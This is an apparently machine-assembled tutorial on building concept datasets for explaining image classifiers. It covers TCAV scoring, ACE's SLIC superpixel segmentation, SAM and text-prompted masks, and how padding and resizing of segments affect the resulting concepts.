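# Building concept datasets by segmenting and clustering images, to explain how a classifier recognises a class

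## What a concept dataset is and how it explains an image class

An image classifier is a neural network that takes an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as zebra, police van or basketball. People who build or rely on a classifier often want to know how it recognises a class, for example whether it identifies zebras by their stripes, their outline or the grass they usually stand on. A concept-based explanation lists visual ideas that a person can recognise and gives each one a number for how much it matters to the class.

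To compute that number, the method needs examples of the idea. A concept dataset is a set of images, or pieces of images, that represents one visual concept, such as fifty pictures of striped things for "striped" or fifty cut-out wheels for "wheel". *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues, 2023) uses "concept" in this sense, to mean an abstract idea represented by a set of images with a shared meaning. People can collect these sets by hand, or a program can assemble them from the class's own images by cutting the images into segments and grouping the segments that produce similar activity in the network.

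### Why a heatmap of one image does not explain the class

The best-known alternative is the saliency map, a heatmap that marks how much each pixel of one image mattered to its classification. Many saliency methods compute it from the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. On a photograph of a zebra, the map may be brightest along the animal's flank, but it doesn't show whether the stripes or the outline made the difference, and it applies only to that photograph. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two cat pictures whose maps differ in how bright the ears are. Neither map shows how important ears are for cats in general, so a person has to go through the pictures one by one and form an impression. Explanations of a single prediction are called "local", and those of a whole class or model are called "global".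 Newer methods still aim to find concepts that hold across a whole dataset, including the method that *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) sets out to improve.

Kim and colleagues also measured how well people read saliency maps. They built a training set of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a one-word caption written into each picture, and trained four networks on versions with different proportions of wrong captions. A network could learn to use the picture, the caption, or both, and its accuracy on images without captions showed approximately which it had learned. Fifty people looked at saliency maps from two of the networks and rated how important the picture and the caption were. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident roughly as often when wrong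 as when right.

On the same task, TCAV, the concept-based method the paper proposed, tracked the ground truth closely. The experimenters helped it by supplying example sets for the two cues they had planted, but someone explaining an ordinary classifier does not know the cues in advance.

### From a set of examples to a score

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes in the numbers that the previous layer produced and computes new ones, and these new numbers are the layer's activations. For a chosen layer $l$, the activations that an image $x$ produces, written out as one long vector, are the image's embedding at that layer, $f_l(x)$. If the layer has width $w$, height $h$ and $c$ channels, the embedding has $w \times h \times c$ entries. The remaining layers turn the embedding into a score for each class. Write $h_{l,k}$ for the function that takes an embedding at layer $l$ to the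 score of class $k$. (This score is the logit, the raw number before any conversion into a probability.)

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) starts from a concept dataset and a random set of arbitrary images for contrast. The network computes embeddings for both, and a linear classifier learns to separate the two groups with a flat boundary in activation space. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the unit vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the concept's examples. It is written $v_C^l$ for concept $C$ at layer $l$.

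The next step takes each image of the class and asks how the class score changes when the image's embedding moves a tiny distance along the CAV. This is a directional derivative, and Kim and colleagues call it the conceptual sensitivity:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon\, v_C^l) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

A saliency map uses the same kind of derivative, taken for one pixel at a time. Here the direction stands for a concept, so one image yields one number per concept. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images, $X_k$, for which that number is positive:

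$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{x \in X_k} \mathbf{1}\left[\, S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0 \,\right]$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of images in $X_k$, and the bracketed term equals 1 for an image with a positive sensitivity and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a layer has only two activations and the CAV for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8). For one zebra photograph, the gradient of the zebra score is (2, −1). The sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, which is positive, so the photograph counts towards the TCAV score. For another, the gradient is (1, −1) and the sensitivity is −0.2, so the photograph does not count. If 41 of 50 zebra photographs have a positive sensitivity, the TCAV score is 41/50 = 0.82, meaning that a small move towards "striped" raises the zebra score in 82% of the photographs. Because the TCAV score uses only the sign of each sensitivity, a photograph with a sensitivity of 0.4 counts as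 much as one with a sensitivity of 40, so the score does not show that stripes make up 82% of the decision.

A score of 0.5 means that the move helps in half of the images but not in the other half, so the concept has no consistent effect on the class. Scores well below 0.5 mean that the concept tends to count against the class. Meaningless directions also score 0.5 on average. Any two groups of images yield a CAV, even two random ones, and a random direction is as likely as its reverse. Reversing a direction turns a score of 0.82 into 0.18 (provided no sensitivity is exactly zero), so the scores average out to 0.5. A single meaningless direction can still score far from 0.5, so Kim and colleagues train many CAVs against different random sets and accept a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) analyses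 in detail how the CAV and the score shift with the random set.

The method confirmed some expectations about GoogLeNet and Inception-V3, such as that red matters for recognising fire engines and stripes for zebras. It also found the concept "female" highly relevant to the class "apron", although nobody had trained the network on gender. Small sets of pictures were sometimes enough. With 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine, the method rated "arms" as more important for dumbbells than the other concepts tested.

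One medical classifier grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. A kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade had a fairly high score for mild disease, and the model often graded mild cases as moderate. This is probably the most useful kind of result, because it connects a known error to something a doctor can name.

TCAV scores can mislead when concepts occur together. Gupta and Narayanan (2024), in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, report an objection from Goyal and colleagues, who made test images in which vertical lines were red and horizontal lines green. A network can learn to classify these images by line orientation alone, and colour will still receive a high TCAV score. A high score is evidence that the class score rises along a direction in the network's activation space, but whether the named concept is the reason depends on what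 else the concept's examples have in common.

### The limits of hand-labelled concepts

TCAV tests concepts that the user supplies. The usual ready-made source is Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes merging five existing collections into Broden to label the individual units of a network with concepts. Broden covers 1,197 concepts, among them 584 kinds of object, 234 parts, 47 textures and 11 colours. Most of the labels mark exact pixels, while scene and texture labels apply to whole images.

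Every label in Broden corresponds to an English word, and merging the source collections discarded distinctions of position. A region that one collection labelled "left front cat leg" counts in Broden as "cat" and as "leg", plus a colour such as "black". A user who suspects that a classifier relies on front legs will find no concept dataset for them. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a unit will score badly in their method if it matches a recognisable concept missing from Broden. TCAV cannot score a concept that has no examples.

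In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) mainly argue against hand-labelled sets because the space of possible concepts has no clear limit and the people who choose from it may choose badly. In their results for the class "basketball", the most important concept in Inception-V3 was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. They looked through 50 training images and found a jersey in 48. A user with a list of labelled concepts might have tested "ball", obtained a respectable score and never learned that jerseys mattered more.

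Even when a labelled collection contains a concept, the concept's CAV can depend heavily on the choice of collection. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, observe that researchers have chosen collections almost entirely by which ones have labels. They trained CAVs for the same 32 concepts on two parts of Broden, ADE20k and Pascal, and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Classifiers could learn the concepts reasonably well from either collection, but the average similarity was below 0.1, so the two CAVs for a concept such as "ceiling" pointed in mostly different directions in the network's activation space.

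The explanations also differed between datasets. When a simpler method that correlates predictions with labelled concepts was applied to a scene classifier's "hockey arena" class, it gave grandstand, goal and ice rink, among others, on ADE20k, but plaything and road on Pascal. The paper recommends using images that resemble the model's training images. Taking the examples from the class's own training images follows this advice about as closely as possible.

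### Finding the concepts automatically

Ghorbani and colleagues do this in Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), the method on which most later work in this line builds. They set three aims for a concept rather than defining it exactly, and they don't claim that the list is complete. Meaningfulness means that an example makes sense on its own and that different people see much the same meaning in it. A patch of striped hide meets this aim, unlike a single pixel. Coherency means that examples of one concept look alike and differ from those of other concepts. They checked both of these aims with human participants. Importance means that the concept must be present for the network to classify images of the class correctly.

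The procedure starts with a trained classifier and some images of one class, called the discovery images, and has three steps. First, a segmentation program divides each image into connected regions, called segments, at several levels of fineness, so that some segments hold a texture, some a part and some a whole object. Second, each segment is resized to fit the classifier's input, the classifier computes an embedding for it, and a clustering algorithm groups segments whose embeddings are close together. Each cluster left after outliers are removed serves as a concept dataset. Third, TCAV scores each concept dataset for the class. Posada-Moreno and colleagues count five steps in the same procedure because they list the resizing of segments and the choice of random sets separately.

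The output is a list of scored but unnamed clusters. A reader has to look at the segments to decide what each cluster shows, such as wheels or asphalt. For police vans, the tyre and the police logo were among the most important concepts. Asphalt also formed a cluster, because it appears in almost every picture of a police van, but it was unimportant. The scoring step is needed because clustering only finds what the images of a class have in common, which may not affect the network's prediction.

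The third aim is to find concepts that are necessary for recognising the class, which TCAV does not quite measure. A small step towards "wheel" might raise the police van score in nearly every image, even if the network would still recognise a van whose wheels were out of sight. Ghorbani and colleagues treat the scoring method as replaceable, and they tested necessity separately by removing concepts from images. ACE's automatic approach can also only find concepts that are visible as groups of pixels in the discovery images. A user with a hand-made set of dotted textures can test whether dots count against "zebra", but ACE cannot test this because zebra photographs rarely contain dots.

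### Three things called segmentation

The word "segmentation" refers to three different operations in this literature, and the choice among them affects what a concept dataset can contain. Superpixel methods divide an image into small patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colour, without identifying objects. SLIC, a popular method, does this by clustering pixels locally on colour and position. Giraud and Clément (2024) stress in *Superpixel Segmentation* that the patches, unlike objects, should also be roughly similar in size. Semantic segmentation, as defined in *Panoptic Segmentation* (2018), assigns every pixel a category from a fixed list, so all the grass in a picture is labelled "grass" and anything not on the list has no category of its own.

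Unnamed masks are regions that a model groups together without assigning them a category. The standard source is Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM). For *Segment Anything*, Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023) encouraged annotators to mark objects they could name, but did not collect the names. SAM can return a whole object, a part and a subpart for the same point in an image. It produced about 100 masks per image for the accompanying dataset, which has no class labels, according to Meta AI (2023). ACE uses superpixels, which would divide a zebra's flank into several patches of hide. SAM might mark the whole animal and its head, while semantic segmentation would label every pixel of the animal "zebra".

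The newer model in *SAM 3* (2025) accepts text prompts, so its masks can come with names, although it has trouble with terms outside its training domains. For concept discovery, text prompts also have the same problem as labelled concepts, because somebody has to think of the word first.

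## Choosing the images and dividing them into segments

Before the classifier computes anything, a user of ACE has to choose the discovery images and a way of dividing them into segments. No later step can recover a concept that these choices leave out.

### The discovery images

Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE on 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and drew 50 discovery images at random from each class's training images. TCAV gives usable scores with only 10 to 20 examples of a concept, and Ghorbani and colleagues found that 50 images supplied enough examples, possibly because the concepts appear in many pictures of their class. Grobrügge and colleagues used 400 images per class for HU-MCD (Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery), a 2025 successor to ACE that they tested on ten ImageNet classes.

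The number of images matters most for concepts that only a minority of them show. If one image in ten shows a concept, a random sample of 50 contains about five such images, which is fewer than the 10 to 20 examples TCAV usually uses, unless some images yield several segments. A sample of 400 contains about 40. If only one image in a hundred shows the concept, a sample of 50 has a 61% chance of missing it (0.99 to the power of 50), compared with 2% for a sample of 400. ACE also discards clusters whose segments come from only a few images, so a rare concept can disappear even when the sample includes it. Such a concept may matter little to the class as a whole but still account for a particular kind of error.

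In *DCBM*, Prasse, Knab and colleagues (2024) also used 50 images per class, about 4% of ImageNet's training images. They gathered visual concepts from these images and trained a new classifier to base its predictions on them. The classifier was slightly less accurate when they used fewer images. A few images per class therefore seem to be enough to find the common concepts, but rare ones could be missing without much effect on average accuracy.

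Even a large sample can be unbalanced. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) reports that about 75% of ImageNet's pictures of leatherback sea turtles show the animal on a beach and only 15% underwater. A random sample of 50 would contain about 38 beach pictures and seven or eight underwater pictures. Sand would probably form a large cluster, but the blue-water cluster might be removed as too rare.

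Whether this imbalance is a fault depends on the purpose. If the aim is to find out what a network learned from ImageNet, the sample should keep the imbalance, because the network learned from the same pictures and may well rely on sand. A sample of only swimming turtles would not reveal any such reliance. Similarly, HU-MCD found human hands among the concepts for "tailed frog", which it could not have found in wildlife photographs without people. If the aim is to explain how the classifier behaves on pictures from an underwater camera, the discovery images should come from that camera.

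The images can come from one class or several. Grobrügge and colleagues let users pool the whole training set, which produces concepts that several classes share, such as wheels. Pooling is useful for questions about the classifier in general, but segments showing concepts specific to one class then make up a smaller share of the total.

### How SLIC draws superpixels

ACE divides each discovery image into segments with SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering). Ghorbani and colleagues tried several superpixel methods and chose SLIC for its speed and performance. SLIC adapts k-means, the clustering algorithm that ACE later uses to group the segments.

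SLIC describes each pixel with five numbers, as *Automatic ladybird beetle detection using deep-learning models* explains. Three give its colour in a system called CIELAB: lightness (L), a scale from green to red (a), and a scale from blue to yellow (b). The other two are its horizontal and vertical position (x and y). In CIELAB, the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to people. For an image of $N$ pixels and a request for $n$ superpixels, the algorithm works as follows:

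1. It places $n$ starting centres on a regular grid with spacing $S = \sqrt{N/n}$, and shifts each one slightly if it would otherwise sit on an edge.
2. It computes the distance from each centre to the pixels in a window of $2S$ by $2S$ around it.
3. It assigns each pixel to the centre with the smallest distance.
4. It moves each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels, then repeats the assignment until the centres barely move. About ten rounds are usually enough.
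5. It merges any stray fragments into a neighbouring superpixel, so that every superpixel is one connected region.

The distance between pixel $i$ and centre $j$ combines a colour distance $d_c$ and a distance on the image $d_s$:

$$d_c = \sqrt{(L_i - L_j)^2 + (a_i - a_j)^2 + (b_i - b_j)^2}, \qquad d_s = \sqrt{(x_i - x_j)^2 + (y_i - y_j)^2}$$

$$D = \sqrt{d_c^2 + m^2 \left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2}$$

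Dividing $d_s$ by the grid spacing makes the formula behave similarly for large and small superpixels. When the compactness setting $m$ is low, colour dominates and the superpixels follow colour edges closely, often with ragged shapes; as $m$ increases, position starts to dominate and the superpixels approach a grid of squares.

Suppose a pixel lies between two centres on a grid with a spacing of 77 pixels. Centre A is 60 pixels away and differs from the pixel by 10 units of colour, while centre B is 20 pixels away and differs by 20 units. With $m = 10$, the combined distances are 12.7 to A and 20.2 to B, so the pixel joins A, which is closer in colour. With $m = 40$, they are 32.7 and 22.5, so the pixel joins B, which is closer in position.

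The compactness setting can change which concepts are available. Black and white hide differ greatly in lightness, so on a zebra with wide stripes, a low compactness can produce superpixels that each follow a single stripe. A cluster of plain black superpixels can't test whether the network relies on striped texture. A higher compactness makes it more likely that one segment contains several stripes. Ghorbani and colleagues report how many superpixels they requested but not the compactness, so anyone repeating their procedure has to choose it.

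SLIC is fast because its limited window means that each pixel is compared with only a few nearby centres. The work therefore grows in proportion to the number of pixels, however many superpixels the user requests, as *Relevance maps* notes. *Image Segmentation of Brain MRI Based on LTriDP and Superpixels* describes a weakness in the averaging step. Pixels that land in the wrong superpixel in the first round pull its centre off course, and the error can grow in later rounds. To reduce this error, the paper updates each centre using only pixels whose brightness is close to the centre's original value. Medical scans often have no colour, so *SLIC-Former*, a method for outlining the liver in CT scans, replaces the three colour numbers with a single brightness value.

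### Three sizes of segment

ACE runs SLIC three times on every image, with requests for 15, 50 and 80 superpixels. The classifier in the original experiments, Inception-V3, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 89,401 pixels in total. The grid spacings at that size are:

| Superpixels requested | Calculation | Spacing | Average share of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | √(89,401 / 15) | about 77 pixels | 6.7% |
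| 50 | √(89,401 / 50) | about 42 pixels | 2% |
| 80 | √(89,401 / 80) | about 33 pixels | 1.25% |

Together the three runs give about 145 segments per image, or roughly 7,250 for a class with 50 discovery images. Every pixel belongs to three segments, one at each size.

Ghorbani and colleagues chose three segment sizes to capture textures, parts and whole objects. A 33-pixel patch of a police van might contain only white paint, while a 77-pixel patch in the same place might contain the whole logo. Using several sizes also helps when the same thing appears at different distances from the camera. In one case, ACE put two car windows into the same concept although one was twice as big as the other.

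Even in the 15-segment run, which produces the largest segments, a superpixel covers 6.7% of the image on average and at most about 27%, because SLIC assigns pixels only within a window of $2S$ by $2S$. A zebra that fills half the image is therefore always split into several segments, and ACE captures "whole objects" only when they are fairly small in the frame. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest tuning the settings to each class in future work, because a natural landscape may contain fewer concepts than a city street.

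### Why ACE did not use semantic segmentation

A human could produce excellent segments by cutting only the meaningful regions out of the images. Semantic segmentation networks automate something close to this. In 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues gave two reasons for using superpixels instead: the best semantic segmentation methods were deep neural networks, which need more computation, and most of them could not divide an image at several resolutions.

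"Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations", which introduced ACE, acknowledges that some superpixel segments are meaningless and that others mix several textures or objects instead of isolating one concept. A patch at the edge of a wheel, for example, may contain tyre, bodywork and road. ACE relies on the clustering step to filter out these segments, assuming that a badly cut segment will resemble few others and end up as an outlier. This works for accidental mixtures but not for regular ones. If the tyre touches the road in every picture, the patches that contain both will resemble one another and may form their own cluster.

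Neither of the 2019 reasons is strong today. SAM offers masks at several levels of detail, and segmentation is faster too. *SAM 3* reports 30 milliseconds for an image with more than 100 detected objects on an H200, a data-centre processor. At that rate, one pass over 400 discovery images takes about 12 seconds.

### SAM masks

HU-MCD replaces superpixels with masks from SAM, using the largest of SAM's three image encoders. For each image, Grobrügge and colleagues keep SAM's finest division and use every mask that covers at least 1% of the image. In an image of 299 by 299 pixels, 1% is 894 pixels, or a square with sides of about 30 pixels. The smallest mask allowed is therefore slightly smaller than the average superpixel in ACE's finest run, but other masks can be much larger than any superpixel. A mask also usually ends where the object or part ends.

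The resulting concepts include whole objects, parts and surroundings. The masks also look better to a reader, because a wheel is cut out without a corner of the road attached. With these settings, however, a bird's eye or a small badge can fall below the 1% limit in a wide shot. HU-MCD also keeps only one division of each image, so it lacks ACE's overlapping segments of different sizes. When SAM separates a van into wheels, windows and panels, no segment in the finest division contains the whole van.

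SAM masks can also explain a single prediction without clustering. *Explain Any Concept* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) runs SAM on one image and treats each mask as a concept for that image. To reduce the computation needed for scoring, it approximates the classifier with a lightweight surrogate model for each input. The result can show that a particular wheel mattered to a prediction, which is easier to read than a pixel heatmap. The explanation is local because the method doesn't connect the wheel in one image with wheels in others, and it produces no concept datasets.

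SAM works best on everyday photographs. *A Comprehensive Survey on Segment Anything Model for Vision and Beyond* (2023) warns that someone could misapply Explain Any Concept to medical images by using unrelated concepts such as cats or trains. SAM may also produce neat masks that follow the wrong boundaries for the field. This is harder to notice, so a specialist should check a sample of the masks before clustering.

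### Detectors and square patches

Object detectors are another source of regions. Prasse and colleagues compared several, including Mask R-CNN and DETR, with SAM, SAM 2 and Grounding DINO, a detector that takes text prompts. They cut out the rectangle around each detected region, so a crop of a bird's wing normally includes some background. They could also exclude regions above or below a chosen size. Unprompted models cover the entire scene, including background objects. They could direct Grounding DINO's search with lists of parts, such as the standard labels for bird anatomy, and expected this to produce fewer regions that would be more relevant to the class.

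They pool the regions from all classes, usually into 2,048 clusters, and the new classifier bases its predictions on those clusters. The concepts therefore describe how the new classifier works, whereas ACE's concepts explain an existing one. The same regions could still serve as segments for ACE.

Fixed square patches need no segmentation model. Grobrügge and colleagues explain that CRAFT, another concept discovery method, uses squares to avoid having to fill in the space around an irregular segment. The patches still need rescaling before they go through the network. Squares cut across objects in arbitrary places, which is a serious drawback for photographs of vans or frogs.

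Square tiles can cut through objects, but this matters less for material that has no clear objects. In *Predicting biochemical recurrence of prostate cancer with artificial intelligence*, Pinckaers, van Ipenburg and colleagues (2022) adapted ACE to a network that estimates how soon cancer will return after surgery. Their images of prostate tissue measured 768 by 768 pixels at a fixed scale of one micrometre per pixel. They divided the images into tiles of 256 by 256 pixels and discarded any tile that was more than half white space. Because the scale is fixed, a gland that looks large in a tile is large, which can matter for diagnosis. SLIC could have followed colour edges in the tissue, but the arrangement of cells and glands over an area is often more informative than any single outline. A pathologist who did not know the network's predictions examined 25 examples from each cluster and could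 interpret the tissue patterns.

A program can also use a saliency map of each discovery image to select patches before clustering them. It adds up the map's values inside each patch and keeps only the patches with the highest totals. This saves computation on large images that are mostly background, and it makes the selection depend partly on the classifier. But any errors in the saliency map carry over to the selection. Selecting patches this way also removes the comparison that made ACE's asphalt result informative. If the saliency map gives low values to the road under a police van, asphalt never becomes a concept, and the explanation cannot show that it is common but unimportant.

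### Naming the concepts first

All of these methods segment the images first and leave a person to name the resulting clusters. Models that accept text allow the reverse order, in which a person names the concepts first and the model finds the matching regions. Grounded SAM does this with two models. Grounding DINO draws a box around the region that matches a phrase such as "yellow beak", and SAM produces a mask from the box. SAM 3, which Meta released in November 2025, is a single model that takes a phrase and returns a separate mask for every matching object in the image.

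To explain an existing classifier, *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) names candidate concepts before segmenting the images. It asks OpenAI's language model GPT-4o for visual attributes that distinguish each class, then runs Grounded SAM on the class's images with each attribute as the prompt. It uses two filters to choose which concepts to keep.

The occurrence filter requires Grounded SAM to find the concept in at least 15% of the class's images. If $D_c$ is the set of images of class $c$ and $M_k(x)$ is the mask for concept $k$ in image $x$, the occurrence rate is

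$$\frac{|\{x \in D_c : M_k(x) \neq \emptyset\}|}{|D_c|}$$

The coverage filter compares the concept's region with the object's region, which Grounded SAM finds when prompted with the class name. Their intersection over union, the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover, must average at least 20% over the images. Elisha and colleagues write the formula for the combined masks of all the concepts, but they describe discarding individual concepts that fail the threshold.

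This rule is hard for an individual concept to meet. A beak that lies entirely within the outline of a bird and takes up a tenth of its area has an intersection over union of only 10%, so it fails. A region outside the object scores zero because it shares no area with it. Jerseys would fail for "basketball" if the class name produces a mask of the ball, and so would the beach for "leatherback sea turtle" and the hands for "tailed frog". Elisha and colleagues argue that human-aligned concepts may reduce the influence of spurious correlations on explanations. However, if the classifier relies on the background, a filter that removes the background hides a problem that a user would want to find.

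The filters kept 348 concepts for a dataset of bird species and 189 for one of dog breeds. For ImageNet, the count is 3,602 in the main results but 4,602 in the comparison of thresholds, for the same settings. Raising both thresholds to 40% left 1,022 ImageNet concepts, and lowering them to 5% for occurrence and 10% for coverage left 5,835. Both changes worsened the scores on tests that reveal or hide the regions an explanation marks as important. Elisha and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss of distinguishing concepts when the thresholds were raised and to noisy concepts when they were lowered.

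Some proposed concepts are hard to segment whatever the thresholds. For "golden retriever", GPT-4o suggested floppy ears and a black nose, but also a friendly expression and an athletic build, which have no outline. SAM 3, which accepts simple noun phrases such as "striped cat", has the same difficulty. Its developers say phrases can be ambiguous: "mouse" can mean an animal or a device, "cozy" is a matter of opinion, and "mirror" may or may not include the frame. For the test data, they collected annotations from three experts and allowed for more than one valid answer.

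Naming concepts first gives every concept dataset a label, usually produces clean masks, and lets a user gather hundreds of examples of a concept without sorting through clusters. Elisha and colleagues also found that concept vectors from segments matched held-out examples better than vectors from full images that contained the concept (an average cosine similarity of 0.68 against 0.59). The held-out examples were also segments, which favours the segment-based vectors, but the result still supports cutting concepts out of their surroundings.

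This approach does not discover concepts in the strict sense, because the list comes from a language model's general knowledge of a class. The most surprising features a classifier relies on are the least likely to be listed. For example, a language model is unlikely to name a human hand as something that distinguishes a frog. Elisha and colleagues also warn that social biases in the language model could carry over into the explanations. In *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025) choose concepts separately for each image. They use CLIP, a model that measures how well texts and images match, to select the most fitting phrases from a vocabulary, then locate them with Grounding DINO and SAM. This ties the concept names to the images, but the method cannot find concepts outside the vocabulary. Like Prasse and colleagues, they use the regions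 to train a new classifier.

SAM 3 partly removes the need for words, because a user can draw a box around one example and the model finds every similar object in that image. Somebody still has to notice the example first. The two orders also combine well. For example, ACE could find an unexpected cluster of jerseys, and a text prompt could then collect cleaner and more varied examples of jerseys for scoring.

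### Whose units are they?

The classifier under study plays no part in drawing superpixels, SAM masks or text-prompted masks. In *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)*, Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2022) object to ACE because segments that are independent of the model are not necessarily meaningful units for it. SLIC follows changes of colour and SAM follows the outlines of objects, so both would tend to cut an image where a tyre meets the wheel arch, even though a classifier might respond to that very place. ACE does use a network's activations to compare the segments, but only after their boundaries are fixed.

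Vielhaben and colleagues skip segmentation. A convolutional layer (the usual kind in image networks) arranges its activations in a grid, with a vector of numbers at each position. The researchers collect these vectors from many images and cluster them directly. To display a concept, they mark the grid positions whose vectors lie close to it and enlarge the grid to the size of the picture. For the basketball class in VGG16, an older classifier, the clusters corresponded to shirts, heads, the ball, and the floor or walls of the gym. They say they want to reveal the structures that the model exploits, even if these agree less well with concepts that people would name.

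The drawback is that the concepts can be hard to interpret. MCD, a later method from the same researchers, produces blocky regions that may not line up with any object or part, as Grobrügge and colleagues point out. They used SAM to fix this in HU-MCD, and credit it with making the concepts easier for people to tell apart. This is good evidence that the masks suit human readers, but not that the classifier divides images in the same way. For example, a clean picture of a wheel may persuade a reader that the network recognises wheels when it actually responds to any dark, curved edge.

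SAM's bias towards objects may also exclude some concepts. Choi and Lim argue that HU-MCD has difficulty with textures, colours and subtypes of objects. They describe its typical concepts as coarse, such as "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky". Their method found "commercial airplanes", "military aircraft" and "jets", and distinguished landing from flying. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to represent each embedding as a combination of a few features from a large set.

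The criticism is plausible for textures and colours, since a mask of a whole zebra does not separate the stripes from the animal's shape. It is less clear for subtypes, because a mask of a jet contains everything that makes it a jet, and a failure to separate jets from airliners would therefore come from the embedding or the clustering. Choi and Lim support their point with examples rather than a direct measurement of the two methods. Their features also come from CLIP and serve to describe datasets, so, like SAM's masks, they are not the units of a particular classifier.

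Scoring protects against some segmentation problems, because a cluster that is irrelevant to the classifier should receive no reliable TCAV score. It does not help when a segment joins two things that the classifier treats differently, such as a jersey and the arm beside it, or when no segment isolates the pattern that matters. Using several segment sizes or several segmenters reduces this risk because they place the boundaries differently. A later section covers how much this changes the explanations.

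For most photographs, it is reasonable to start by segmenting a random sample of training images with both superpixels and SAM, since superpixels can isolate textures that SAM leaves attached to objects. The table shows when the other options are worth considering.

| Option | What it captures | What it tends to miss | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIC superpixels at several sizes | Textures, colours and small parts, including those in the background | Large objects as a whole; clean outlines | First pass on any kind of image, especially if texture may matter |
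| SAM masks across a class | Objects, parts and surroundings with clean outlines | Textures and colours apart from the object; very small details | Everyday photographs, when people must recognise the concepts |
| SAM masks within one image | The regions behind one prediction | Patterns that hold across the class | Questions about a single decision |
| Object detectors | Complete objects, or parts from a supplied list | Uniform surfaces such as road or sky, depending on the detector | Scenes with many separate objects |
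| Fixed square patches | Texture and structure at a constant scale | Outlines; anything larger than a patch | Tissue, materials and other images without clear objects |
| Patches selected by a heatmap | Regions that a saliency map marks as important | Common but unimportant concepts; anything the map gets wrong | Large images that are mostly irrelevant background |
| Text-prompted masks (Grounded SAM, SAM 3) | Named concepts, ready labelled | Cues nobody thought to name; the background, if a coverage filter removes it | Testing specific suspicions, or adding examples to a concept already found |
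| Clusters of the network's own feature vectors | Patterns that the chosen layer represents in similar ways | Sharp boundaries; sometimes an obvious meaning | When closeness to the model matters more than easy reading |

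## Preparing segments for the network and choosing the layer

Segmentation produces thousands of irregular pieces, many only a few dozen pixels wide. Most classifiers accept only a rectangle of a fixed size, such as 299 by 299 pixels for Inception-V3. A convolutional network slides its filters across the whole rectangle, so every pixel needs a value. The user therefore has to decide what to put around each segment and how large to show it. Both decisions change the segment's embedding and can therefore change the clusters.

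### Cutting out, filling with grey and enlarging

"Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations" describes in two ways how ACE fits segments to the network's input size. In the main text, ACE resizes each segment to that size regardless of its aspect ratio. In the appendix, it pads each segment to that size with a grey value of 117.5, on a scale from 0 for black to 255 for white. Read alone, the appendix could mean that a small segment keeps its original size in the middle of a large grey field.

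The two accounts are consistent if the program pads the segment before resizing it. Posada-Moreno and colleagues, who ran ACE as a comparison for SPACE, describe this order. The program fills the space around the segment with grey, out to the edges of its bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle that contains it. It then stretches this rectangle to full size by bicubic interpolation, which computes each new pixel from a small neighbourhood of original pixels. Grobrügge and colleagues also describe cropping, then padding, then resizing.

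A superpixel from ACE's finest run is about 33 pixels wide, so resizing it to 299 pixels enlarges it about 9 times, and a hole 2 pixels across becomes 18 pixels across. The segment's 1,089 original pixels become 89,401. Interpolation fills the added pixels with smooth transitions but adds no detail. In a 77-pixel segment from the coarsest run, the same hole grows to only 8 pixels. Resizing also distorts shapes when a segment isn't square. A segment 60 pixels wide and 20 tall grows 5 times in width and 15 times in height, which turns a round bolt into an upright oval three times as tall as it is wide.

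Enlarging segments makes sense for ordinary photographs because the distance to the camera varies, and enlarging lets near and far car windows join the same cluster. Ghorbani and colleagues report that resizing worked well in practice, but add that their similarity measure works best with classifiers that tolerate changes of scale and aspect ratio.

In a factory, the camera is often at a fixed distance, so a classifier may have learned that a hole of one size belongs to the part and a hole of another size is a defect. Enlarging segments by different amounts removes that distinction. Posada-Moreno and colleagues wrote SPACE mainly to address this problem.

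### False similarities from colour, outline and magnification

A round segment leaves about 21% of its bounding box grey, a triangular one leaves half, and a thin diagonal strip leaves almost all of it. A zebra's leg and a blade of grass could therefore have similar embeddings largely because both inputs are mostly grey.

Filling part of an image with a uniform colour can bias a network's predictions. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out squares of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet pictures. The predictions of ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, drifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. By the time a quarter of the picture was black, the predictions had little to do with what remained visible.

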